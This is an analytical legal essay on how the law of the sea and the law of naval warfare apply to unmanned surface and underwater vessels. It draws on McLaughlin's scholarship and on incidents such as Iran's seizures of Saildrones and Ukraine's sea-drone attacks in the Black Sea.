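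UUVs must also travel on the surface and show their flag during innocent passage, because Article 20 requires this of submarines "and other underwater vehicles". Veal and colleagues note that the article appears under the heading "Rules applicable to all ships", which suggests that underwater vehicles count as ships, at least in the territorial sea. The duty is awkward for a UUV that normally surfaces only to exchange data or be recovered. A navy could fit a flag or some other marking, but a UUV loses much of its military value if it has to cross on the surface, so navies have a reason to keep their UUVs submerged and hope that nobody detects them.

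### A submerged UUV in disputed waters

McLaughlin starts with a crewed submarine. A coastal state detects it submerged in what the state regards as its territorial sea and reasonably suspects it of collecting intelligence. The submarine's government measures the territorial sea from a different baseline and believes the submarine is outside it. He says this was the situation in 1992, when the American submarine USS *Baton Rouge* collided with a Russian one.

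If the coastal state sank the submarine, the consequences would be grave. McLaughlin cites the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Oil Platforms* (Iran v. United States) for the view that an attack on a warship can be an "armed attack", which gives the victim state a right of self-defence. The court was more cautious than his summary suggests. It did not rule out that mining a single military vessel might be enough, but it rejected the American claim of self-defence on the facts. McLaughlin thinks attacks on warships are so serious because the ships represent their state and carry many of its sailors.

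He then replaces the submarine with a UUV. The offence to the coastal state's sovereignty is arguably the same, and the state may again want to destroy the intruder. But the vehicle costs much less and nobody dies, so its owner would face less public pressure to retaliate. He compares this with the sinking of the South Korean warship *Cheonan* in March 2010, when a North Korean torpedo killed 46 people. South Korea showed great restraint. McLaughlin has no doubt that the danger of a wider conflict would have been far smaller if the *Cheonan* had been unmanned.

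McLaughlin also accepts that more surveillance by unmanned vessels could lead states to use force against them more often. He expects the lower stakes of each incident to outweigh this, but he offers no evidence on how much more common incidents would become or how much less likely each would be to escalate. If incidents became ten times as common and each was a tenth as likely to escalate, the overall danger would be unchanged.

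The argument also depends on the coastal state knowing what it has found. A navy that detects a large submerged object may not be able to tell whether people are inside. If its officers become used to destroying UUVs, they could kill a submarine's crew by mistake. Communication is also a problem. Tuckett explained that the Royal Navy's procedures rely on hailing the master by radio, and that it is hard to work out the intent behind an uncrewed vessel's actions. A submerged UUV may be unable to receive a warning.

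McLaughlin says little about when the coastal state may lawfully fire. He gives a state's UUV the same immunity as a warship, and the remedy in UNCLOS against a warship that ignores the passage rules is to order it to leave. Travelling submerged breaches those rules, but that alone probably would not justify sinking the vehicle. His point about escalation is also harder to maintain under the wider definition of a warship that he later accepted in joint work, because a state that designates its UUV as a warship has a stronger legal argument for treating its loss as an armed attack.

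Actual incidents partly support him. The *Bowditch* dispute ended peacefully. In late August 2022 an Iranian Revolutionary Guard ship began towing a US Navy Saildrone, a small wind-powered USV, in the Gulf. It released the craft after an American patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. A few days later an Iranian warship seized two more in the Red Sea and returned them the next day, after two American destroyers had responded. Nobody was hurt, but Iran had seized three craft within a week, which it would hardly have tried with crewed warships. The United States sent crewed ships to recover them, which exposed sailors on both sides to the risk that the unmanned craft were supposed to reduce.

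The loss of an American surveillance drone in June 2019 came closer to causing a war. Iran shot it down near the Strait of Hormuz, and the two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iran but cancelled them at the last moment, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The absence of a crew seems to have mattered in the way McLaughlin predicted, but only after the United States had prepared to attack.

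### Hot pursuit and boarding

The rules for policing the sea also assume that people are on board. *Maritime Autonomous Vehicles* discusses hot pursuit and the right to visit suspect ships. Hot pursuit can begin only after a signal to stop that can be seen or heard from the other ship. A police USV could give the signal and follow, but it carries nobody who could board the other ship. Boarding is also of limited use when the smugglers' craft is unmanned. McLaughlin and Klein recommended law reform in their 2021 paper, and they returned to the subject after Spanish police seized underwater drug carriers in 2022. In UNSW's *Our laws aren't ready for 'narco-drones' in drug trafficking*, they warned that a remote operator may not "possess" the drugs under Australian law and may be in a country where Australia has no jurisdiction. Destroying the craft at sea might be the simplest response. They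 found that international law does not prohibit this, but that Australia would probably have to change its own law first.

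## Unmanned vessels in naval warfare

In his 2014 chapter, McLaughlin classed an unmanned vessel controlled from shore as a government ship, which gives it the same protection from seizure as a warship. That protection loses most of its value in war, because an enemy may sink a naval vessel without first trying to seize it. The navy that owns the vessel then needs to know whether the vessel may attack, a right that the law of naval warfare reserves for warships.

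### The limits on auxiliaries

A government ship under the control of the armed forces is usually an auxiliary vessel in wartime. Most auxiliaries are tankers, supply ships and survey ships, often with civilian crews. The San Remo Manual counts them, like warships, as military objectives, so an enemy may attack them on sight. As McLaughlin (2021) notes in *Some Legal Aspects of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, auxiliaries may defend themselves but may not start an attack.

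Britain took the same view during the Falklands War. *Maritime Autonomous Vehicles* cites an April 1982 memorandum in which the government lawyer Anthony Aust advised that only commissioned naval vessels could carry out offensive operations. The rule helps each side know which of the other's ships may open fire.

In his 2021 slides, McLaughlin asked whether Sea Hunter could lawfully do its job if it can only be an auxiliary. It was designed to find and follow submarines, and perhaps to attack them. As an auxiliary, it could fire only to defend itself, even though an enemy submarine could torpedo it without warning. Immunity would not permit it to attack, because immunity only prevents other states from arresting or searching the vessel.

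A navy could try to work around the limit by having Sea Hunter track the submarine and leaving a crewed warship to fire. Auxiliaries already work close to combat roles. In early 2024, the British auxiliary *Cardigan Bay* joined two American warships in a mine-clearing exercise. But no treaty specifies how much an auxiliary may contribute to another vessel's attack, and supplying the target's position until the torpedo hits is a large contribution. A warship could also launch Sea Hunter and keep control of it, so that any attack would be the warship's own, but this would waste much of the value of a craft designed to spend a month at sea alone.

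The US Navy can turn a crewed auxiliary into a warship by giving it a military commander and crew. Whether it can do the same with an unmanned vessel depends on the disputed definition of a warship in Article 29. McLaughlin would leave that definition alone because other government ships have the same immunity as warships, but this reason holds only in peacetime. In war, a navy has a reason to want the wider definition, which the joint works of 2020 and 2023 provide.

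### Warship, torpedo or mine

A navy might instead treat the craft as a weapon. In *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, Nasu and Letts (2020) compared three ways of classifying a vessel that can navigate and attack by itself. The table lists the main consequences they found.

| Class | Special requirements | Passage through foreign territorial seas | Use in war |
|---|---|---|---|
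| Warship | A commander and a crew under military discipline | Innocent passage, like other ships | May attack, blockade, and visit and search |
| Torpedo | Must become harmless after missing its target | No right of passage | A weapon, subject to the rules on targeting |
| Naval mine | Must not endanger peaceful shipping; the user must record and announce danger zones | No right of passage | A weapon, subject to the rules on targeting |

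Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which also regulates mines, requires torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed their target. Technology has blurred the line between the two weapons. The American CAPTOR mine waited on the seabed and launched a torpedo when it detected a submarine, and another American mine travels to its position under its own power. Nasu and Letts think the designer's intention will probably decide how a craft is classified. A craft is likely to be a torpedo if it is meant for a single attack, but not if the navy can recover and reuse it. The rule is hard to apply even to single-use craft. A conventional torpedo that misses runs out of fuel, but a craft that can turn round and search again has no obvious moment at which it has missed.

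Classifying an explosive USV as a weapon fits McLaughlin's general view, since he already treats unmanned vessels as a means of warfare. It may also avoid the rule that only warships can attack. That rule limits what ships may do, and armed forces have long fired at enemy ships from the coast. When Ukraine sank the Russian cruiser *Moskva* in April 2022 with missiles launched from shore, the question of whether the launcher was a warship did not arise. An explosive USV steered from the same coast by the same armed forces is not very different from those missiles.

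The comparison with a torpedo is much less convincing for Sea Hunter, which is meant to return from its missions. Its owner would also want it to follow submarines through foreign straits and territorial seas in peacetime, and for that it must legally be a ship. A torpedo that enters a foreign territorial sea without consent violates the coastal state's sovereignty. A government that called the vessel a ship in peacetime and a weapon in war would invite objections to both claims.

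Warship status also has disadvantages. Some coastal states already want notice before foreign warships pass, and Nasu and Letts warn that counting unmanned craft as warships could make more states resist the passage of crewed warships too. Neutral states might refuse entry to unmanned warships while still admitting crewed ones. Unmanned vessels would also have little use for some belligerent rights, such as stopping a merchant ship to inspect its papers and cargo, because they have no crew to send aboard.

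Nasu and Letts do not say which class is correct, because they think that depends on what states come to accept. But like Bartlett, they do not want states to wait, since governments rarely give up a weapon that has proved useful.

### Civilian operators ashore

The person steering an unmanned vessel may be a civilian in an office, which raises the question of what happens if the enemy captures that office. The best guide to how McLaughlin would approach this question is McLaughlin (2025), *Some current (and enduring) challenges in the application and interpretation*, an article on the law of naval warfare in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. The article does not discuss unmanned vessels, so applying it to remote operators is an inference.

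McLaughlin warns that two decades of counterterrorism and land warfare have led lawyers to apply the rules of land warfare at sea without enough care. On land, a commander has to decide whether each person is a combatant, a civilian, or a civilian who has lost protection by taking a direct part in the fighting. At sea, the commander identifies a ship or aircraft, and the people on board share its status. McLaughlin therefore holds that an enemy attacking an auxiliary need not count its civilian crew as incidental civilian casualties. He acknowledges another view, that the attacker must count them but the military gain will usually outweigh their deaths.

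Captured crews are also treated differently under the law of naval warfare than civilian fighters are on land. In March 1915 Charles Fryatt, the civilian master of the British steamer *Brussels*, tried to ram a German submarine that wanted to stop his ship. The German navy later captured him, tried him as an unlawful fighter and executed him in 1916. In McLaughlin's view, this wrongly applied a rule of land warfare at sea. A civilian who attacked soldiers on land could face prosecution for it, but a merchant crew may resist capture and become prisoners of war if the enemy takes them. He sees a similar mistake in an Israeli commission's report on the 2010 boarding of the *Mavi Marmara*, a ship trying to break the blockade of Gaza, because the report applied the land concept to the ship's crew as well as its passengers.

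The targeting rule adapts easily to unmanned craft, since an enemy can classify and sink a vessel without considering who is on board. The rule on prisoners is harder to adapt because it depends on whether a civilian operator ashore counts as a member of the vessel's crew. If so, the operator has a good claim to prisoner-of-war status. If not, the operator is a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, whom the enemy may attack during the operation and prosecute afterwards for acts that would have been lawful for a sailor.

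McLaughlin's chapter points to the harsher answer, because he doubted that people ashore could man a ship. The 2020 article's wider idea of a crew mainly helps military operators, who need it least because members of the armed forces are entitled to prisoner-of-war status wherever they work. Navies can avoid the difficulty by putting sailors at the controls of any vessel that may fight.

McLaughlin's 2025 method also creates a difficulty for unmanned warships. If lawyers should respect the old naval rules and their history, they have some reason to reserve the right to attack for ships that meet the traditional definition of a warship. McLaughlin might reply that the definition's history is about discipline, as his joint work suggests. But the same caution applies to comparing an explosive USV with a coastal missile, because the comparison draws on land warfare to answer a question about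 naval warfare.

### Responsibility for autonomous attacks

An unmanned vessel's software may choose the target when no operator is in contact with the vessel. McLaughlin's chapter explains how existing law would still apply to the people behind the attack. Legal obligations begin before the vessel enters service, since Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires each party to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Reviewers would use test results to judge whether the vessel can tell military targets from civilian ones, and whether it would cause disproportionate harm in the conditions where the navy expects to use it. If the vessel later behaves differently, the state has to review it again, and people who keep using it may be liable for the consequences.

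A commander must then take precautions before each attack, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military. For an autonomous vessel, this means knowing how it has performed and where it tends to fail. The commander must also choose the available weapon that best avoids civilian harm. An autonomous vessel's record of distinguishing targets counts for or against sending it, depending on how it compares with a crewed vessel's record in similar conditions.

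After an incident, commanders have a duty to investigate what went wrong and to change how they use their forces. McLaughlin finds it inconceivable that a navy would fail to rigorously investigate the first casualties caused by a fully autonomous vessel. A commander who then ignored the findings could face prosecution under the doctrine of command responsibility.

Even so, McLaughlin allows for accidents in which nobody is criminally liable. He imagines an autonomous USV that mistakes a vehicle full of refugees for a military one and fires a missile at it. The attack would count as such an accident if it resulted from a combination of innocent errors.

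Critics call this a "responsibility gap". Robert Sparrow and colleagues describe the worry that a machine could become so autonomous that it is hard to hold any human responsible for what it does. Sparrow had written about the problem before he worked with McLaughlin. McLaughlin concedes in his chapter that impunity will sometimes result, but points out that blurred responsibility has let people escape punishment before. If someone blurred it on purpose, prosecutors could still turn to conspiracy, complicity, or aiding and abetting.

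This is a good answer for a single accident but a less satisfying one for a large fleet of autonomous vessels, where what the law tolerates as an exception could become the usual result. The duty to inquire also depends on evidence, and a UUV that sinks with its records leaves investigators little to examine. The weapons review is less reliable than the chapter implies. In their 2017 article, Sparrow and colleagues, McLaughlin among them, regretted that compliance with Article 36 was "far from universal". The United States has not ratified the protocol, although it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

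In the 2021 slides, McLaughlin said the key legal issue for future regulation was a weapon's ability to tell civilians from combatants, rather than "meaningful human control" over it. He thought the sea was a good place to test autonomous weapons because it has fewer civilians and larger, more recognisable targets than a city. Sensors and a database could distinguish a passenger liner from a warship. If one side turned the liner into a troop transport, the other could update its database entry. He suggested that states consider banning autonomous weapons in particular settings, such as crowded cities, instead of everywhere.

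A database works better for warships, which remain targets whatever they are doing, than for merchant ships. According to the San Remo rules that Nasu and Letts discuss, an enemy merchant ship becomes a target if it makes an effective contribution to military action, refuses an order to stop or actively resists a search. Software would have to interpret the ship's behaviour as well as recognise its shape. For example, an engine failure might look like a refusal to obey, and a frightened crew might not answer the radio.

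### Rescue after an attack

A vessel that stays in the area after sinking a ship may be the only one near the survivors. The Second Geneva Convention requires the warring parties to take "all possible measures" to find them. Sparrow and colleagues argue that this duty also gives designers a reason to equip unmanned vessels for rescue. Everyone who goes to sea in wartime benefits from being able to expect rescue, and few ships ever have to provide it. Once a ship has sunk, leaving its crew to drown does almost nothing to help the other side win. But engineers ashore have less personal reason than sailors to protect the custom, because they will never be in the water themselves.

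One could object that nobody expects a mine, a torpedo or a cruise missile to rescue anyone, and that the duty to rescue belongs to human beings, for whom an unmanned vessel is only a tool. Sparrow and colleagues reply that a torpedo destroys itself when it hits, while many unmanned vessels will remain nearby. The question did not arise for older weapons because, until recently, no craft could help with a rescue unless people were on board. If human beings have the duty, they also need tools that let them carry it out.

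Rescue equipment would make unmanned vessels larger, more expensive and perhaps less reliable, and a rescue could reveal an unmanned underwater vehicle's position. The article accepts that an exception to the duty to rescue may sometimes be necessary, as it is for crewed ships. But the usual reason for excusing a crewed ship is the danger to its own sailors, which does not apply to an unmanned vessel. The article does not treat extra cost or reduced performance as decisive either, since the laws of war often require forces to give up an advantage.

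They propose different capabilities for different craft:

- Vessels with suitable sensors could report the position of survivors to other forces. Finding one person in the water is very difficult, but life rafts and jackets that give off light or signals are easier to detect.
- Larger USVs and UUVs could release life rafts and flotation devices. A UUV might do this without surfacing.
- Very large vessels, roughly the size of a small warship, might eventually take survivors on board. Their designers would have to stop prisoners from seizing or sabotaging the vessel, and find some way to provide medical care.

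The authors exempt craft that destroy themselves in the attack, and they see less need for equipment when a crewed ship controls the vessel from nearby. Their case is strongest for large vessels that operate alone for long periods. Their reading of Article 18 is open to doubt because the article does not specify what equipment states must build, and they themselves suggest a new obligation as an alternative, supported by the same moral reasons. Their most modest proposal is hard to refuse because reporting a position costs little.

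A state that calls its craft a vessel rather than a torpedo also makes it easier to argue that the craft should help survivors, since other vessels must and torpedoes have never had to.

### Ukraine's sea drones

Ukraine has tested many of these rules in the Black Sea. It scuttled its flagship in 2022 and has since fought the Russian fleet largely with missiles and USVs. On 1 February 2024, a Ukrainian military intelligence unit remotely steered several Magura V5 USVs into the Russian missile corvette *Ivanovets* off Crimea, sinking it.

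Existing law covers this attack fairly well. The *Ivanovets* was a warship and therefore a lawful target. Military operators controlled the attacking craft, which destroyed themselves on impact. Under the test of intended use these craft resemble torpedoes, and the second *Newport Manual* also classes such boats as weapons. Ukraine did not need to claim that they were warships. The rule on torpedoes that miss their targets is more troublesome. In September 2022 an explosive USV washed up near Sevastopol, and the Russians destroyed it. If the craft was legally a torpedo, it should have become harmless by then.

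Later craft are harder to classify. Ukraine said that on 31 December 2024 a Magura armed with missiles shot down a Russian helicopter. In October 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, presented new, reusable versions of its Sea Baby, one with a rocket launcher and another with a machine gun. A boat that fires and returns to port is not much like a torpedo. If it is an auxiliary, it may shoot at a helicopter that is attacking it but may not seek out ships to sink. The usual definitions of both warships and auxiliaries also refer to a state's armed forces, and the SBU is separate from Ukraine's. Ukraine could answer that international law counts any organised armed unit under a responsible command as part of a state's forces.

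On 28 November 2025, Sea Baby drones hit two tankers, the *Kairos* and the *Virat*, off the Turkish coast as they sailed empty towards the Russian port of Novorossiysk. Ukraine said they belonged to the fleet that Russia uses to export oil despite sanctions. The main dispute is whether the tankers were lawful targets. The United States accepts attacks on exports that sustain an enemy's war effort, but many states do not, and neutral merchant ships have additional protection. The dispute would be the same if a frigate had fired, as one would expect from McLaughlin's approach. But a frigate could have stopped the tankers and put an inspection party on board, while the drones could only attack them or let them go. Turkish rescuers were able to take the crew off the burning *Kairos* because it was close to the coast.

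Experts have been trying for years to update the San Remo Manual to cover unmanned vessels. Nasu and Letts based part of their article on a consultation about revising the manual, held at the US Naval War College in December 2019. The University of Queensland's *International Law and Uncrewed Maritime Vehicles* reported that an international group had begun a review, partly to consider how the law regulates unmanned naval vehicles, and said the work "cannot come soon enough". On 3 September 2025, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo announced the start of an update. When McLaughlin's article appeared later that year, no revised text had replaced the 1994 manual, and he wrote that it still needed updating.
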